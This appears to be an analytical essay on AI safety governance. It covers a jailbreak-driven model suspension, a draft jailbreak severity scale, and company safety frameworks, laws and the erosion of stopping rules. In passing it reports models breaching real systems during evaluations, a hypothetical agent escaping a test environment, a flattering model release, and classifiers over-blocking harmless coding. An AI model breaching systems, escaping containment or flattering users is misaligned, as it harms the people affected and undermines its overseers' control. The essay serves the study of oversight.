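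The letter is more convincing about Mythos 5 than about Fable 5. Fable's classifiers already blocked much security work and passed it to Opus 4.8, so the suspension changed nothing for those requests. Teams with Mythos 5 went at least two weeks without a tool that had no equal, and any serious flaws they would have fixed in that time stayed open longer. A halt meant to make hacking harder can therefore also make it easier, and an estimate of the harm that includes only lost sales and working hours leaves this out. Nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unfixed.

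There are also few figures for Anthropic itself. The company warned in its IPO prospectus that similar orders could follow and damage its reputation, but Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports no estimate of what the June suspension had cost. The forecasting company FutureSearch modelled the effect on Anthropic's value 90 days ahead. After the government lifted the order, FutureSearch's pessimistic estimate rose from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one company's forecasts, and they concern investors rather than customers.

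The suspension may have done more lasting damage to customers' trust, particularly abroad. Nolan quotes French and British politicians who concluded that their countries should not depend on models that a foreign government can switch off. A customer who agrees may keep a second supplier or choose a weaker model with published weights, and will still have the extra expense or the lower performance long after Fable's return.

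### The new classifier and its false alarms

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and, as before, blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. If exactly 1% of attempts got through, and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting at least one through in 69 tries. Anthropic says the answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. According to the company's own comparison, Opus could have found the same vulnerabilities, so for this technique the new classifier mostly changes which model answers.

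The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it doesn't show how well the safeguards resist others. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which had led the government to order the suspension.

The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and those also go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not say how often this happens. Fable 5's classifiers were already designed to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin, and had made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

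By September Anthropic had loosened the safeguards again. Some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, and questions on medicine or biology would trigger 85% fewer, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Without the starting rates, nobody outside the company can tell whether programmers were better or worse off than before the suspension. Joseph Perla, who runs a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. A classifier that blocks too much drives customers away slowly, so the harm is harder to see than the harm from an outage.

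### Four criteria for judging a jailbreak

Developers and governments had no agreed way to decide how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed one when it restored Fable 5 and published a fuller draft in July. It is developing the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates jailbreaks on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale from CJS-0, which calls for no urgency, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

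The rating comes from four scores. On the evidence that Anthropic published, Amazon's finding would probably score as follows:

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available | Zero, because weaker models did the same |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on | Low to middling: it found several vulnerabilities but did one kind of task |
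| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Middling: the request was simple, but it produced exploit code only once |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could come across the technique | High, because programmers ask models to fix code every day |

An assessor adds the four scores unless the capability gain is zero, in which case the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. This exception makes sense if each point stands for a multiple, such as ten times as many people able to use the technique. Adding points then amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities, and a gain of zero makes the product zero.

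Amazon's finding would therefore have been rated CJS-0, and under this framework nobody would have had a reason to withdraw Fable 5. But that rating depends on the single judgement of whether there was any gain. An assessor who found a slight gain and scored it 1 would also have to count the other three criteria, one of them high, and the rating could jump by more than one level. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether there was a gain, so they could have used the framework to decide what to test, but not to settle their disagreement.

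Anthropic illustrates the importance of capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak today scores zero because every scanner can already find the flaw. This is sensible for one model at a time, since blocking one of ten equally good ways to find a flaw protects nobody. But across the industry, each company can point to competitors' models that can be jailbroken to show that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing, so the standard loosens as models improve, even though nobody decides to loosen it.

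The draft scores a jailbreak by what it lets an attacker do, which solves a problem with the simpler rule that any successful jailbreak is a failure. Under that rule, a developer with a wide safety margin would fail more often, because it blocks more harmless requests and so gives testers more to get past, and it could improve its record by blocking less.

#### Could the score trigger a halt?

The published framework doesn't tie any score to withdrawing a model. Anthropic promises only to have staff watch the main reporting channels around the clock and to begin preliminary measures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one someone is using to cripple a power grid.

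Software could do part of the scoring by replaying a reported technique on Fable 5 and several weaker models, then running any exploit code against an isolated copy of the target. An exploit either works or fails, so this test avoids the unreliable judges that make many safety evaluations unfit for automatic halts. If the weaker models do as well, Fable could stay on while engineers fix the gap. If only Fable succeeds, software could send all security-related coding to Opus 4.8 and page a person. Customers could still use Fable for everything else, so a false alarm would be tolerable. This test would probably have given an answer on Amazon's finding the first evening.

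The replay tests only what the reporter asked for, so a low score doesn't prove that the technique can't do more harm. Anthropic partly allows for this by treating the total as a minimum, which assessors may raise but never lower. They might raise it if a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if several jailbreaks are worse together. People need to make those decisions, as well as any decision to withdraw the whole model. Discoverability is also hard to automate, since scoring it means guessing what attackers know.

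Who does the scoring matters as much as the formula. Anthropic would judge its own product, with a large financial interest in a score of zero. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and rate it themselves. Its four criteria are similar to Anthropic's, but one covers whether the technique works only in a single exchange or also in a long task by an agent. Anthropic's draft doesn't score this separately, and it is a useful addition because an agent can carry out an attack that a chatbot can only describe.

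CNAS also matches the response to the risk, from a patch, through wider repairs and identity checks, to cutting off public access. In June the government went almost straight from a phone call to an order that Anthropic could obey only by cutting off public access. Identity checks prepared in advance would have made the order less damaging, but they would also have burdened every customer who meant no harm.

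Anthropic called its July text an early draft and asked for criticism. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* discussed the comparison with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have used for two decades to rate flaws in ordinary software. Anthropic's safety report on the next version of the model, Mythos 5.1, still links to the July draft, and the company does not appear to have published a revision.

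## Written rules for stopping a system and the pressure to loosen them

The order that took Fable 5 offline set no test for bringing it back. AI companies have their own written rules, called frontier safety frameworks, for how dangerous a model may become before they must protect it better or stop work on it. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others promised to publish such frameworks, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. The latest published frameworks of these three companies fall short of the second promise. None includes an automatic halt, and only OpenAI's contains a plain instruction to stop when a model reaches a given level of ability.

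### What would make each company stop

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July 2026, promises a delay in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that has helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. In other situations, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

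Neither promise covers a situation that could easily arise, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic also writes that it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so no particular failed test leads to a delay.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) has a clearer trigger. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards strict enough for that level. OpenAI sets score limits for automated tests in advance, but crossing one doesn't decide the outcome by itself. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which top management can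 accept or reject.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, uses alert thresholds to warn that a model may be nearing a dangerous level. When a model reaches a threshold, staff assess the risk and write a response plan. Google DeepMind can release a model at a dangerous level to the public only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk, but it doesn't say who performs this function. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

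| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop | A judgement that a model is highly capable, in two competitive situations | A judgement that a model has reached the Critical level | No set trigger, but a model at a dangerous level needs approval before release |
| Systems already in service | Risk reports every three to six months | A review if the safeguards seem not to work | A possible update to the risk assessment |
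| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Top management, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed governance function |
| Who can waive the rule | No separate waiver, but the officer interprets the policy and the board can change it | Top management can reject the advice | The governance function can skip the assessment for low-risk releases |
| How a system returns | Anthropic has a strong safety argument, matches its rivals or loses its lead | OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards | The governance function accepts the remaining risk |

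None of the three documents has a specific rule for withdrawing a model already in service, and all three cover only catastrophes. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The case of the chatbot that fails its check at three in the morning falls far below that threshold, so these documents would not help the engineer on call.

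OpenAI does have an automatic halt outside its framework. In November 2026 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, training runs have no internet connection, and software stops a run if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet anyway. Another mechanism stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The internet check is a good automatic trigger because software can detect a connection without judging what the model has written.

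### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that a person overseeing one can interrupt it and bring it to a safe halt. A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A business using a system that poses a risk to people's health, safety or rights must suspend it, though this duty, like the others, leaves the decision to people.

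Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

Even then, a company may have a working stop button but no good way to tell when to press it. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that the Act gives little practical guidance. A company that builds a recruitment tool on another developer's model is responsible for the whole tool, but may not get the technical information it needs to show that the tool complies.

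The EU has a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to hold back, restrict or withdraw a model if they find its risks unacceptable. Unlike the halt promised in OpenAI's framework, this commitment covers models already in service, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The act doesn't require anyone to stop a model. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The act's strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the highest fine, $1 million per violation,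 is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the act close to California's law, which has no such ban.

These laws rely heavily on what companies write about themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, notes that legislators increasingly use the frameworks to hold companies to account. But a company's best-known framework may not be the legally binding one. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements. It uses its *Preparedness Framework* for practices that go further. Anthropic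 also covers its legal duties in separate documents. A company could therefore break a promise in its voluntary policy without breaking the law.

Australia's standard for AI in government agencies is the only one of these rules that specifies when software should act alone. It reserves automatic rollback for critical failures that an agency has defined in advance and leaves other failures to people. This is the right distinction, but the standard only recommends this approach, applies only to government, and doesn't list the critical failures.

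### Two proposals from 2023

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that when a model failed a set of tests for dangerous abilities, its developer would pause certain research and notify its competitors, who would pause related work. The companies would analyse the danger together, put precautions in place and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The paper describes four ways to enforce this: public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor and law. It also warns that competitors who agree to hold back their products may violate antitrust law.

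Nobody has set up such a scheme. The closest thing to a trial came in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its training and publicly explained why. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic had said its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents, but the two companies did not pause together.

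*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that all companies stop when one company fails a test. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors also depends on what other companies do, but it has the opposite effect, because one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise.

*Deployment corrections*, by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, was a plan for a single company. It adapted the stages of a cybersecurity response: prepare, monitor, act, then recover and learn. Many of its measures are now routine, including fallback models, blocked accounts and limits on tools, though companies may have adopted them without reading the paper. It also called for developers, standards bodies and regulators to agree on when to use such measures. They have not agreed, and the draft scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic published in July 2026 is only a start.

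### How the companies have changed their promises

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The change log in the current policy shows how that commitment weakened.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. Staff would instead use all the evidence to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. A model able to copy itself and survive on its own would now trigger further testing, but not automatically stricter safeguards. Anthropic also let improvements to a model accumulate for six months between full assessments, up from three. It said that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that the three-month schedule left teams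 too little time to improve their methods. These are good reasons, but the changes also removed rules that had left managers little discretion.

In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its ASL-3 security standard did not have to protect models from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. This may well be correct, but when a company relaxes a standard a week before having to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether the argument or the deadline prompted the change.

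The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It says that if only the careful companies paused, the careless ones would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful ones could no longer do leading safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

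The argument works only if a pause would lead competitors to add more risk than the pause removes. Suppose that Anthropic's work adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and that a pause would remove all of it. With four competitors, the pause would make the world less safe only if it led each of them to add, on average, more than an extra quarter of a point. Anthropic gives no estimate of either effect. Its argument is plausible for a pause of several years, but much weaker for one of two weeks, which would hardly make a company lose its place in the industry.

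Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told *Time* that giving up fixed thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. This is the best objection to the new policy, because even a badly placed threshold can force people to have a discussion they would otherwise postpone.

Later revisions tightened the rules in some ways and loosened them in others. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it might pause in situations other than the two in which it had promised to, and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, the power to request an outside review. In July it narrowed its threshold for automated research. The threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace of progress steady. Anthropic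 reasons that such a trend might continue, and that the threshold should catch runaway self-improvement. Even so, the change means AI could do much more of Anthropic's research before the stricter rules applied.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a danger. Version 2 removed it because OpenAI judged that persuasion needed society-wide solutions and did not meet its new criteria for severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the need for a wider response doesn't excuse OpenAI from doing its own part. He is right that a wider response is compatible with action by OpenAI, although OpenAI kept rules on political manipulation outside the framework.

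The same revision tightened other parts of the framework. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the revision for taking seriously the risk from misaligned models used inside the company. But the post points out that OpenAI doesn't specify how certain it must be that its safeguards work, and so concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI had written that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. But when it could not rule out that level for its Astra model in August 2026, the April 2025 version was still in force, without detailed safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI told reporters that it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It then worked out the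 stricter requirements while part of the work on Astra continued under tighter controls. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

The rule's wording allows this, since development must stop only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. The new requirements were also much stricter than the old ones. Still, OpenAI set the standard for Astra after seeing what Astra could do, with a release approaching. If OpenAI had written the Critical standard in 2025, outsiders could have checked the model against it.

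On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios. The company does not appear to have published the new version. The tightening since August therefore consists of practices, such as wider monitoring and the gate before internal use, that OpenAI could reverse more quietly than it could amend a published framework.

#### Google DeepMind

In its first framework, of May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would put further deployment or development on hold, or take extra measures such as more precise testing, if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready. The current process relies on response plans and approval before release. For misuse risks, it requires safeguards on how people use a model only when the model is available outside the company, because Google DeepMind considers its ordinary controls on staff sufficient.

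Version 3.1 also added protection by introducing lower capability levels to catch dangers that are significant but not severe, and by raising the recommended security for models that people could misuse.

One clause lets staff change the alert threshold if a model sets off an alert but they judge that it is still far from the dangerous level. An alert that goes off too early does need adjusting, but someone other than the people who want to continue should make the change, because those people have just learned exactly how far they must move the threshold.

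#### When a competitor releases first

All three companies allow themselves to accept more danger because of what competitors do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind counts poorly protected rival models as a reason to think its own release adds little danger. Anthropic can make the same argument, but the board and the trust must approve any decision that depends heavily on it.

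The argument for these clauses, that a safeguard achieves little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, often holds for misuse but not for accidents. If an agent breaks out of one company's test environment and into a hospital's network, it makes no difference that a competitor's agent might have done the same. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this by listing competitors' models as a factor in judging safeguards against misuse, but not safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI's clause doesn't make this distinction.

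These clauses can also lower standards step by step. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on some scale and a competitor releases a model with safeguards rated 4. OpenAI could drop to 5 and still be the safer of the two. If another company then released a model with safeguards rated 2, OpenAI could drop to 3. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

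### Why safety gates loosen

A company usually bears the cost of a false alarm itself, while other people suffer most of the harm from a missed one. The chatbot in the earlier example does $200,000 of harm an hour if it is unsafe. If the chance of that is 15.4%, the expected harm from keeping it online is about $30,800 an hour, while taking it offline costs $20,000 an hour. But if the company bears only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected loss from keeping the chatbot online is about $3,100 an hour. The company would then never save money by halting, even when halting would reduce the total loss to everyone. A manager who wants to loosen the rule may therefore be right about what is best for the company.

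Safeguards also cost money every day, while the disasters they prevent are invisible. The Next Web reports that OpenAI will not charge customers for its expensive new monitoring, so the monitoring could be an early target for budget cuts. Launch dates add pressure because missing one is public and immediate. OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' misgivings, which shows how a favourable business measure can outweigh a vague worry. But the company has also resisted such pressure, withholding GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its developer conference.

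Teams can loosen a gate without changing its limit. Suppose that a check catches 90% of unsafe releases, and a team whose release fails makes a superficial change and tries again. If the results are independent, an unsafe release has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts ($1 - 0.9^5$). Training the model on the kind of question it failed raises the chance further. Both practices make a pass much weaker evidence that the release is safe.

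#### How exceptions become routine

The best-known evidence comes from the American space shuttle. On its second flight, in 1981, hot gas damaged an O-ring, one of the rubber seals in the booster rockets. After worse damage in 1985, NASA managers placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each flight. Six flights returned safely, but on the next, in January 1986, a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke up, killing all seven people on board.

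In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers and managers came to accept damage outside the design limits because earlier flights had survived it. But six successes were weak evidence of safety. Even if each flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would have been a 78% chance that all six succeeded. An AI company that has waived a failed test for six releases without any known harm has equally weak evidence of safety, or weaker if the harm is hard to see.

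Regulators face similar pressure. In 2001 the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that workers could check for cracks. The owner preferred to wait for a scheduled stop in the spring, and the two sides settled on mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick. Nobody was hurt, but the commission's inspector general concluded that the commission had agreed to the delay largely to spare the owner expense.

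These cases show how people gradually weaken a safeguard, but not how often exceptions lead to disaster, because nobody investigates the thousands that end well. In the study of intrusion-detection rules described earlier, which covers ordinary practice, maintainers added more than five times as many exclusions as they removed. AI companies have published nothing comparable about their own waivers.

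### Keeping the rules from wearing down

The easiest remedy is to set the limit before anyone knows the result. For each release, the company would write down the test, the judge, the number of trials and the score that triggers a halt, and give a dated copy to someone outside the team. Anthropic objects that fixed tests go out of date, which is a fair reason not to keep one test for years, but a company could still fix the test for a single release. A stricter limit could take effect at any time, while a looser one would apply only from the next model onwards.

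A company that sets a fixed limit still needs a way to correct real mistakes in its tests, such as the misconfigured health test that led OpenAI to revise Astra's published scores. It can run the old version through the same test and have someone with no stake in the launch check the set-up. It should also record every attempt, including the four failures if a release passes on the fifth try, and the final attempt should use questions the team has never seen.

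Someone other than the launch team should be responsible for the limit. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and every waiver of them, with no responsibility for schedules or costs. None of the three AI companies describes an authority that independent. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision with the chief executive, and OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations to the people who run the business. A person who is responsible for the limit but gets no credit for a good launch may block too many releases. The company can limit this by publishing how many blocked releases turned out to be safe.

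Some waivers are necessary, because a hospital may depend on a system that failed its test for a trivial reason, and a rule without exceptions would endanger patients. A waiver should name the person who granted it, give the reason and expire on a set date, perhaps after 30 days. Each renewal should require approval from someone more senior than the last approver, so that a waiver becomes harder to extend each time. The commission that investigated the Challenger disaster found that NASA had no system requiring all levels of management to consider waived launch constraints. Counting each emergency override as a failure and reviewing it, as Google does in its error-budget practice, would also help. An automatic gate makes these rules easier to enforce, because nobody can continue past a failed test without a waiver.

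Outside auditors can check whether a company follows its own rules, but they need access and independence. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right. It promises a fuller outside review only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the report's public version leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their criticisms, but the policy gives them no power to stop a release.

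OpenAI began a trial of a closer arrangement in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes work by four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to evaluate OpenAI's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors use a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This should reveal more than a finished report would. Access would be most useful if it included the log of failed tests and waivers, because weakening enforcement of the stopping rules will be visible there well before it is visible in harm to users.
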